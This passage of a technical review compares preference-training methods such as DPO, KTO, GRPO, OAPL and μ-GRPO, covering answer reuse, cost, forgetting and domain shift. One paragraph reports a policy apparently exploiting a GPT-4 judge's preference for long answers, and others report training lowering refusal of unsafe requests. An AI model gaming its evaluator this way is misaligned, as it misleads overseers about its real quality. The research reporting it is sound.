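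The humanline changes can also be explained as ordinary optimisation. When the reference model is one update behind, log-ratios reflect only the latest change to the policy and are probably small. DPO's weighting factor then stays close to 0.5 for every pair, however much the policy has already learned. KTO's weights stay close to their peak, and GRPO with two answers always has advantages of 1 and −1. All three losses would therefore make similar updates, raising the probability of good answers and lowering that of bad ones with nearly constant weight. This could explain why their corrected scores were within about three points of one another. The moving reference could also explain why long runs can become unstable, since nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point. Early clipping would limit the damage from tokens whose probabilities change abruptly.

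The mathematical link to human perception is also weak. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of winning money. In the theory, the parameter for the strength of the distortion lies between 0 and 1, but in the limiting case that produces clipping, the corresponding parameter grows without bound. The same construction can also produce almost any clipping range. Liu and colleagues found the range of 0.22 to 4.48 by tuning, not by measuring human perception.

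Mathematics is an awkward case for the theory because a program decides whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the reasoning is in language, an assumption the optimisation account does not need. A decisive test would measure how people perceive the probabilities of a model's answers, use the measurements to predict a clipping range, and compare that range with others. The researchers consider such measurements intractable for outputs as varied as text, and present their method's success as an empirical regularity.

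## Experiments that reuse old answers, and what reuse saves

In the humanline mathematics runs, the policy generated answers less often, but the total number stayed the same. Training on answers long after generating them saves time because machines wait and switch tasks less. Training on the same answer several times can also reduce the number of answers a developer needs. Either way, some of the stored information goes out of date sooner than the rest:

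| Stored item | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|
| A person's label | When the standard of judgement changes |
| The text of an answer | Gradually, as the policy becomes less likely to write it |
| A score from a verifier or reward model | When the verifier or reward model changes |
| A GRPO advantage | When the policy's success rate on the prompt changes |
| The reference model's log-probabilities | When the developer resets the reference model |
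| The old policy's log-probabilities | Never, because they record how the answer arose |

### A cost example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and makes three passes over them. DPO with one pair per prompt needs 20,000 answers, generated once. GRPO with groups of eight and fresh answers on every pass needs 10,000 × 8 × 3 = 240,000, which is 12 times as many. Larger groups account for a factor of four and fresh sampling for a factor of three. The last column shows GRPO with a single group per prompt, used on all three passes:

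| | DPO | GRPO, fresh answers | GRPO, reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to generate | 20,000 | 240,000 | 80,000 |
| Judgements | 10,000 comparisons | 240,000 scores | 80,000 scores |
| Answers processed in training | 60,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Answers the reference model must evaluate | 20,000 | 240,000, if the KL penalty stays | 80,000, if the KL penalty stays |

A verifier judges answers with almost no compute, so most of the compute goes to generation and training. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, timed GRPO on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Generation took 37% to 67% of the total time. Eliminating generation time entirely would therefore make these runs only 1.6 to 3 times as fast if nothing else changed.

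With human judges, labelling soon costs more than generation. At one minute per comparison, the DPO labels take 167 hours. Judging each of GRPO's 240,000 fresh answers at the same speed would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Developers avoid this by training a reward model on the comparisons.

### Repeated passes over preference data

Most of the gain from a preference dataset tends to come in the first pass or two. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports using DPO to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid a forbidden topic. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, reports training Qwen3-8B on people's choices between two versions of an answer, with ties allowed. It has two conditions, called labelled and unlabelled. The table gives the percentage of successes on the first task and of correctly predicted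 choices on the second:

| Passes | Avoiding a topic | Advertising, labelled | Advertising, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 47.9 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| 3 | 82.8 | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| 4 | – | 50.8 | 55.4 |
| 5 | – | 50.5 | 55.8 |

The first pass produced 85% of the total gain on the first task, and two passes produced at least 90% in both advertising conditions. The topic-avoidance run used a beta of 0.5, and its researchers suspect this limited the later gains. The advertising figures measure how well the model predicts choices, and Tang and colleagues found that this kind of accuracy had little relation to the quality of the text a policy generates.

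The quality of generated answers can peak well before the end of the first pass over the data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a two-pass DPO run on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rate was highest within the first tenth of the first pass, when the answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. The researchers suspect that the policy quickly exploited the GPT-4 judge's preference for long answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar early peaks in summarisation, where most runs with a low beta did best after a quarter of one pass.

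DPO training usually makes one pass over the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists DPO settings for eight open models, mostly taken from their published recipes, and seven use a single pass. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several modifications of DPO, reports its best results after three passes. But the researchers had tuned the other settings for three passes, and the AlpacaEval scores after two and four were almost equal, at 50.9 and 50.6.

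### How overfitting shows

Training loss is a poor warning sign of overfitting because it usually keeps falling. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) follows a 2.8-billion-parameter model through five passes of DPO. Before the model began to overfit, training mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly and seldom corrected a wrong ranking. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially only long after overfitting had begun.

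A large margin can also hide damage to good answers, as in the earlier worked pair. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks. One overfitted, and its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. The best guide for choosing a checkpoint was whether correct answers still had positive log-ratios. This rule may not apply elsewhere, because in the summarisation experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, win rates at first rose while preferred answers became less likely. Win rates fell only after the likelihood of preferred answers had dropped further.

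Validation loss, measured on pairs kept out of training, is another common guide. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that this loss was generally lowest after the first pass for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The training data already repeated each preferred answer in three pairs, each with a different rejected answer. In one setting with beta at 0.05, the larger model ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the researchers raised beta to 0.2 to prevent this.

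Making more pairs from the same prompts does not add much information. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on writing sonnets. With 65 pairs from 65 prompts, DPO gave a very small improvement over SFT. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, no checkpoint improved on the starting model. The experiment was tiny, so it is weak evidence about datasets with thousands of prompts.

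There is less evidence on repeated passes with KTO. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports keeping the best checkpoint from just before the loss levelled off, for both DPO and KTO, to limit over-optimisation. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by training GPT-2 for two passes over 400 preference pairs. KTO ended much further from the reference model, with an average KL divergence of 2.76 per token, against 1.13 for DPO. However, this version of KTO computed its reference point from the preferred answers instead of mismatched pairs, and averaged it over tokens while summing the log-ratio of each answer. The drift may therefore not be typical of standard KTO.

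The same researchers added PPO-style clipping to both losses and made several updates on each batch. Clipped KTO drifted least, at 0.41. With clipped DPO, three updates per batch raised the share of test pairs ranked correctly from 51% to 56%, but with five, accuracy collapsed and the KL divergence rose above 60. Each evaluation set had only 100 pairs, so the collapse is much clearer than the improvement.

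The number of passes is also hard to compare between the two methods because KTO usually needs a higher learning rate, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results were more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting.

### Why online training uses stale answers

Most GRPO runs also train on slightly outdated answers. Tian and colleagues treat four updates per batch as standard, so only a quarter of the answers come from the current policy. Asynchronous systems add further delay.

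Even fresh answers are slightly off-policy when the inference software that generates them assigns them different probabilities than the training software does. Ritter and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which sudden increases in this mismatch contributed to the collapse of GRPO runs.

Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.25. With the same parameters, the training software gives it 0.30, which rises to 0.33 after an update. GRPO's usual ratio is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1. A common correction multiplies this by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, which gives 0.33/0.25 = 1.32. Such corrections, called importance weights, vary more as the policy moves away from the model that generated the answers, so developers often clip them or discard the tokens with the most extreme weights.

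### μ-GRPO: four rounds of generation

Tian and colleagues tested how stale the training answers could get. They trained each model for 4,096 updates, with 32 prompts per update. Standard GRPO refreshed the generating model every four updates, or 1,024 times. Their method, μ-GRPO, generated a large batch of answers, made 1,024 updates on it, and did this four times. Both methods used the same total number of answers.

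On this schedule, plain GRPO with ratios clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2 lost the gradient from more and more tokens and levelled off at a lower accuracy. Relaxing the limits to 0 and 5 gave fast early progress, but training later collapsed.

The researchers traced the collapse to wrong answers. Suppose training has lowered the probability of a token in a wrong answer from 0.30 to 0.00002. Its ratio is now below 0.0001, and the policy would almost never reach the tokens that follow it. Those later tokens may still have ratios near 1, because each ratio is calculated given the preceding text, so GRPO keeps pushing their probabilities down strongly.

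Removing only the tokens with tiny ratios from the loss did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens after the first such token did. μ-GRPO combines the relaxed limits with a simple veto, which excludes a whole wrong answer from an update if any of its tokens has a ratio below the threshold. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and total training time:

| Model | GRPO, refreshed every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 | Hours, GRPO every 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
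|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |

μ-GRPO clearly repairs most of the damage from stale answers. Its small leads over standard GRPO are less certain, because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks that they report.

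μ-GRPO is described as about twice as fast as standard GRPO, but the average speed-up over complete runs was 1.53 times. On DeepSeek's model, it reached standard GRPO's accuracy 2.2 times as fast, but the complete run was 1.2 times as fast. On Qwen3-8B, the complete run was 2.2 times as fast, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. In a coding test, training time fell from 98.9 to 45.7 hours and accuracy fell from 39.3% to 38.6%.

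Since the number of answers was the same, the savings came from running the hardware more efficiently. The developer could unload the training software during generation, which left more memory for producing answers in parallel. In an asynchronous version, raising the maximum lag from 4 updates to 1,024 cut the share of time the trainer spent waiting for answers from 24.2% to 0.6%.

Generating new answers during training still helped. With 4,096 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 48.0 with four rounds of generation, 46.1 with two and 45.7 with one.

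### Replaying individual answers

μ-GRPO delays the use of answers, while experience replay trains on some of them again. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, kept recent answers in a store and added them to later batches. Each batch contained all its fresh answers, plus half as many old ones. The program deleted any stored answer after ten training steps.

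It chose old answers with a probability proportional to the square root of the size of their advantage. In a group with one correct answer out of eight, the correct one has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so the correct answer is 2.65 times as likely to be reused as each wrong one. This method gives more weight to rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

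The stored advantages stay fixed, since updating them would require a new group, but the ten-step limit restricts how outdated they can become.

The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with three random seeds each. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Model size | GRPO | GRPO with replay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.18 ± 0.19 | 11.79 ± 0.25 | 0.61 |
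| 1.7 billion | 15.86 ± 0.10 | 16.46 ± 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 4 billion | 27.77 ± 0.98 | 29.43 ± 2.25 | 1.66 |

The largest gain was at 4 billion parameters, but it is also the least certain because results varied most at that size. A single run at 8 billion parameters, with a smaller batch, showed no gain.

Simpler versions of replay did worse. When the program drew whole groups from a common pool of fresh and old answers, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 to 1.8 points below ordinary GRPO. In single-seed tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, extending the age limit for old answers from 10 to 60 steps lowered accuracy from 16.58 to 15.28.

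Replay added training work without reducing the number of answers generated per step, so Yoo and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter runs after they had processed the same number of tokens in training. Replay led by 0.75 points on four competition benchmarks and had used 86% as many prompts. It therefore saved about 14% of fresh answers, far less than the threefold saving in the cost example.

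### OAPL: applying DPO's closed form to old answers

Ritter and colleagues avoid importance weights altogether. Their method, optimal advantage-based policy optimisation with lagged inference policy (OAPL), starts from the same KL-regularised objective as DPO but measures the KL divergence from the snapshot that generated the answers. With that snapshot, π_gen, in place of the reference model, DPO's formula for the best policy π* becomes

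β × log( π*(y | x) / π_gen(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) = β × log Z(x)

DPO removes the unknown V(x) by subtracting one answer from another. OAPL estimates it instead. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the generating snapshot, and a stored group is a sample of exactly those answers. For G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the estimate is

V̂(x) = β × log( [exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_G/β)] / G )

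The estimated advantage is the reward minus V̂, and the loss on each answer is

OAPL loss = ( β × log( π(y | x) / π_gen(y | x) ) − [ r(x, y) − V̂(x) ] )²

Two of the eight answers in the earlier group were correct. With beta at 1, V̂ is log((2e + 6)/8) = 0.357, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.643 and a wrong one has −0.357. The loss is zero when correct answers are e^0.643 = 1.90 times as likely as before and wrong ones are 0.70 times as likely. That would raise the success rate from 25% to about 48%. If an update overshoots these ratios, the squared loss moves the policy back toward them, which clipping can't do.

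If V is exact, the best policy has zero loss on every answer, so the solution is the same wherever the answers come from. The policy can therefore train on old answers for many updates. Every L updates, the program copies the policy into the generating model and discards the old answers, so that each estimate of V comes from a single snapshot of the policy.

On competition mathematics, OAPL with L at 50 was more accurate than a GRPO run whose answers were at most one update old. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL training also remained stable with L at 100.

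For programming, the researchers tried to match DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a version of GRPO. Starting from the same base model, they generated eight answers to each of DeepCoder's training prompts, removed prompts for which none of the eight was correct, and trained for one pass of about 400 updates. They then generated new answers to 4,000 of the prompts and trained on those answers for four passes. The maximum lag was therefore more than 400 updates.

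The OAPL model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, after training on about 200,000 generated answers, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Counting each of DeepCoder's shorter early answers as half an answer lowers its total to about 580,000, and OAPL still used only about a third as many.

This doesn't show that OAPL itself needs only a third of the answers that GRPO needs. The researchers did not run GRPO with 200,000 answers, and they selected the best of four OAPL checkpoints on the test problems. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured.

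### Why training can work without importance weights

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) proved that, within a broad class of updates, only two approaches can leave the best policy unchanged when the answers come from another model. One uses importance weights for whole answers, but these weights vary too much for long texts. The other includes a KL penalty in each answer's return and subtracts the right baseline.

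The KL approach works because all answers have the same penalised return under the best policy. In the earlier two-answer example, with beta at 1, answer A had a reward of 1 and answer B had 0. The best policy gave them probabilities of 73% and 27%, starting from 50% each. Their returns after the penalty are

A: 1 − log(0.73/0.50) = 0.62

B: 0 − log(0.27/0.50) = 0.62

At the best policy, A and B have the same return once the KL penalty is included, so subtracting the average leaves zero for both. The update therefore stops there, whether the stored data contain mostly A or mostly B. Without the KL penalty, A would still have a higher return than B, and the update would continue.

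This proves that training stays at the best policy once it gets there, but training also has to reach that policy from limited data. Cao and colleagues' guarantee requires the data to cover every policy under consideration when the baseline is the group average. If a small constant is added to every advantage, the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison. The constant has the same effect as adding some SFT on the stored answers. This keeps the policy near text in the data, a form of caution that researchers call pessimism.

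Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, reached a similar conclusion by studying OAPL's loss. If ρ is the factor by which an answer's probability should change and A is its advantage, the solution satisfies

log ρ + τρ = A/β

The constant τ depends on the baseline and makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with A/β = 5 should become e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely when τ is 0, but only 3.7 times as likely when τ is 1. A positive τ prevents a few high-scoring old answers from dominating the policy.

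For the prompt with a 25% success rate and beta at 1, three baselines give these targets, ignoring random variation between groups:

| Advantage | Target success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward minus OAPL's V | 48% |
| Reward minus average reward | 45% |
| Reward minus average reward, plus beta | 35% |

Small groups make OAPL's V̂ inaccurate, and Sakhi and colleagues prove that this pushes τ below zero, so the target becomes more aggressive than intended. Ritter and colleagues avoided the problem in practice by using two values of beta. For mathematics, they tried 1 and 5 in the formula for V̂, and 0.01 and 0.001 in front of the log-ratio. With a beta of 5 in the formula, V̂ for the group of eight is 0.27, close to the average reward of 0.25.

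Sakhi and colleagues propose the last rule in the table, which needs only one beta and guarantees that τ is at least 1. They trained Qwen3-8B with it at lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, and it remained more stable than OAPL, particularly when beta was small. Their results show that the single-beta version of OAPL suggested by the original theory is fragile, but they didn't test the two-beta version that Ritter and colleagues used.

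### Where reuse fails

How much a policy can reuse data without getting much worse depends on the loss. Kaddour tested several methods on his sequence-copying task with four passes over each batch. A policy-gradient method called DG finished with 48.3% errors, compared with 2.0% when it made one pass. The other methods had more protection against moving too far from the batch, and they performed much better with repeated passes.

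The theory also doesn't cover some cases where developers might most want to reuse data. Cao and colleagues' result for the KL approach assumes that the same tokens always lead to the same situation. This is true of ordinary text, but an agent that browses websites or talks to customers can take the same action twice and get different responses. The penalised returns then differ by chance even under the best policy. The proofs also don't cover μ-GRPO, which uses token-by-token ratios without a KL penalty, so only its experiments support it.

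Old answers also can't show what the policy has learned since they were generated. When Ritter and colleagues removed the programming prompts that the starting model had never solved, they could not know which of those prompts the trained model would later be able to solve. Even if the loss works well on old answers, finding this out requires sampling new ones from the trained model.

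## Measurements of forgetting, generalisation and over-optimisation

Most of the experiments so far scored a policy on the task it was trained on, but training also changes how the model behaves on other tasks. A model that learns to answer chemistry questions may get worse at writing code, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model that learns people's preferences about one kind of text may not apply them to another. Training for too long can make answers worse even on the original task, which researchers call over-optimisation.

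### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with SFT by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT used correct solutions from stronger models. Settings such as the learning rate affect the balance between learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. GRPO learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the benchmarks. SFT also improved accuracy on the new tasks but caused substantial forgetting, most of all when the new task was mathematics. SFT showed the same trade-off in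 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The best predictor of forgetting was a KL divergence between the starting model and the trained policy, measured on prompts from the new task. It averages over the starting model's answers, whereas the KL penalty averages over the policy's (0.22 and 0.19 respectively in the earlier two-answer example). The first measure becomes large when the policy stops giving answers that the starting model gave.

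Shenfeld and colleagues compared possible predictors on a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different policies were perfect. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify beforehand. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains:

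| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the policy's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in parameters, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the best predictor had an R² of 0.71. In the digit task, the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence could also be calculated. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so SFT causes forgetting because of the labels it is usually trained on.

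Training a policy on its own answers tends to keep it close to its starting point. For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers with the remaining 0.4. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The KL divergence from the original policy is then 0.51, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Training on a dataset containing only the second correct answer instead pulls the two probabilities towards 0 and 1, at a KL divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the closest policy that is always correct, though their proof needs a condition that neural networks don't generally meet.

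### Fresh answers or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT both in using fresh answers and in learning from wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed data from other models | SFT | SimPO |

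1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on the policy's own correct answers. SimPO used the same correct answers as SFT and took its wrong answers from an external model. The researchers again varied the settings, with learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the online methods and up to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for the offline ones.

1–0 Reinforce had nearly the same trade-off as GRPO, and SimPO's resembled that of SFT. At equal accuracy on the new task, both online methods had moved much less from the starting model than SimPO and SFT. The source of the answers therefore affected forgetting far more than the use of wrong answers in training, which made little difference.

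However, SimPO is an imperfect substitute for DPO. It has no reference model, and all its data in this experiment came from other models, whereas the standard DPO recipe begins with answers generated by the policy's initial model. The experiment also didn't include online training on stale answers.

### Refreshing the answers once per pass

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the reference model's role directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured accuracy on the other tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety datasets. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement:

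| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

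REINFORCE, an older online method without GRPO's group advantages, learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little, so the group advantages don't explain the low forgetting. In most cases, the KL penalty doesn't explain it either. GRPO had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting with a beta of 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

Avoiding forgetting didn't require fully fresh answers either. Qwen models still forgot severely when trained by SFT on their own correct answers, generated once at the start. When they generated new answers at the start of every pass, they matched ordinary SFT's accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting. Similarly, Lanchantin and colleagues found that occasional refreshing recovered most of online DPO's advantage in mathematics.

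Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting, weaker than Shenfeld and colleagues found. For example, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on its own initial answers to MMLU questions led to less drift than training it on a stronger model's answers (39 against 48), but a larger drop on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL divergence alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiment on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT, but learned the new task more slowly.

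### The learning rate as a rival explanation

SFT and GRPO differ in so many ways that comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of where the training answers come from. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) instead used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every next token. This let them change which model wrote the text while keeping everything else the same. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model had written the text. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Across more learning rates on arithmetic puzzles, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison.

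These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. In distillation, the target is the teacher's probabilities in both conditions, and only the training text changes. Replacing SFT with GRPO changes the target too, and Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment suggests that the target is what matters. But distillation does show that training on text the model didn't generate need not cause forgetting. With at least one of the two loss functions, a low learning rate prevented forgetting without reducing accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' SFT experiments, a low rate reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task, even after ten passes.

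### Direct measurements of forgetting with DPO

These experiments mainly use SFT as the offline method, so they are weak evidence about DPO and KTO. DPO's gradient shrinks as a pair's margin grows, while SFT keeps raising the probability of every stored answer. DPO also uses a reference model, and developers usually run it at a much lower learning rate.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data and measured forgetting on 28 general benchmarks. Under matched training conditions, average performance fell by 2.7% with DPO and by 12.7% with SFT on instructions. In a smaller test on legal data, online GRPO caused about as much forgetting as offline DPO on average, though some models became worse at following protocols such as required formats.

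DPO caused little forgetting on average, but some changes were larger. Performance in other languages fell by about 9% in some models, and Llama models became 7% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. DPO could also undo some of the damage from SFT. Llama models were 13.5% worse at following instructions after instruction tuning, but only 1.7% worse after DPO.

KTO was absent from all of these forgetting experiments, and it weights answers differently from DPO, which could change how far the policy drifts.

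### Preferences in an unfamiliar domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) included KTO in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one domain and tested the models on another. The three shifts were from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence. GRPO and PPO used a reward model trained on the same preferences and kept the KL penalty.

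For Llama's summaries, with both SFT and preference training on Reddit data, these are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won against human-written references, according to GPT-5-nano:

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

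DPO and GRPO were almost equal on news, although Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the domain they train on. DPO had a larger gap between Reddit and news because it did far better on Reddit. PPO's gap was negative because it had become worse than the SFT model at summarising Reddit posts. A small gap is therefore not in itself an advantage.

The pattern also depended on the model. When OLMo trained only on Reddit data, the gaps for DPO and KTO were within about 1.5 points of zero, while GRPO's was 8.3 points. When Llama's SFT stage also included news, DPO won 68.5% of news comparisons, GRPO 60.7% and KTO 55.4%. All the methods transferred well to the cooking questions, though DPO's score was almost 4 points lower with a judge that penalised engineering-style answers.

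The choice of data generally made more difference than the choice of method. The researchers used a larger model's summaries of the news articles as preferred answers and the original summaries as rejected ones. With this data, Llama's win rate on news was 78.5% for DPO, 80.2% for GRPO, 83.0% for KTO and 83.4% for SFT alone. The same procedure brought OLMo's safety score on violent requests to 95.6% after SFT, but adding DPO lowered it to 63.1%. KTO did not cause this drop. Without the larger model's answers, KTO also had the best safety score on OLMo when it skipped SFT (76.5% against 58.1% for DPO).

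Preference training narrowed the range of answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured this by generating 16 summaries of each text and calculating their average difference in meaning. The score fell from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data to 0.24 after DPO. With the larger model's news summaries, it was 0.07 to 0.08 for the offline methods, 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of the summaries followed a pattern from the larger model that begins with "The article discusses". The researchers attribute the online methods' greater variety to both fresh answers and the KL penalty, but didn't test them separately.

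### Preferred answers that lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so the preferred one can become less likely as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. In one set of runs, OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

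This happens because of how a model represents words. Suppose one number stands for each word's meaning, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1, which is towards "Yes". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, a push of size 2 multiplies them by e², e⁻² and e⁻⁴ before rescaling. The result is 76% for "Yes", 24% for "No" and 0.4% for "Never". The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but usually answers "Yes". Real models use thousands of numbers per word, and Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this rule for a simplified network.

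The same effect damaged safety training whose only aim was to teach refusal. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two answers each to unsafe prompts. They preferred refusals to compliance and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of these prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

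Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs would make preferred answers less likely. Their score, CHES, is higher when the model's internal representations of the two answers are more similar. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of text edits between the two answers did not predict this loss. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the fall in refusals but brought a smaller improvement.

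Other remedies change the loss, including two that Oh and colleagues used in their comparisons. RPO adds an SFT term averaged over the length of the preferred answer, and DPO-Positive penalises any large fall in that answer's probability. Razin and colleagues left KTO for future work.

In this case, the harm came from training on answers sampled from the policy's own starting model. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from various other models caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. The answers in those pairs differed more clearly, whereas sampling both answers from a model that nearly always refuses produces many pairs of similar answers.

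GRPO has a milder version of the problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct answers often gain very little probability, or lose some, because updates against wrong answers also affect similar correct ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links this effect to training collapse in agents that use search tools. The effect is strongest when wrong answers resemble correct ones or when the policy gives the wrong ones a low probability. Ignoring all wrong answers would remove the harm but also the information in them, so *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) suggests reducing the influence of only the harmful tokens. Unlike offline DPO, GRPO can penalise a bad answer once the policy starts to generate it.

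### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

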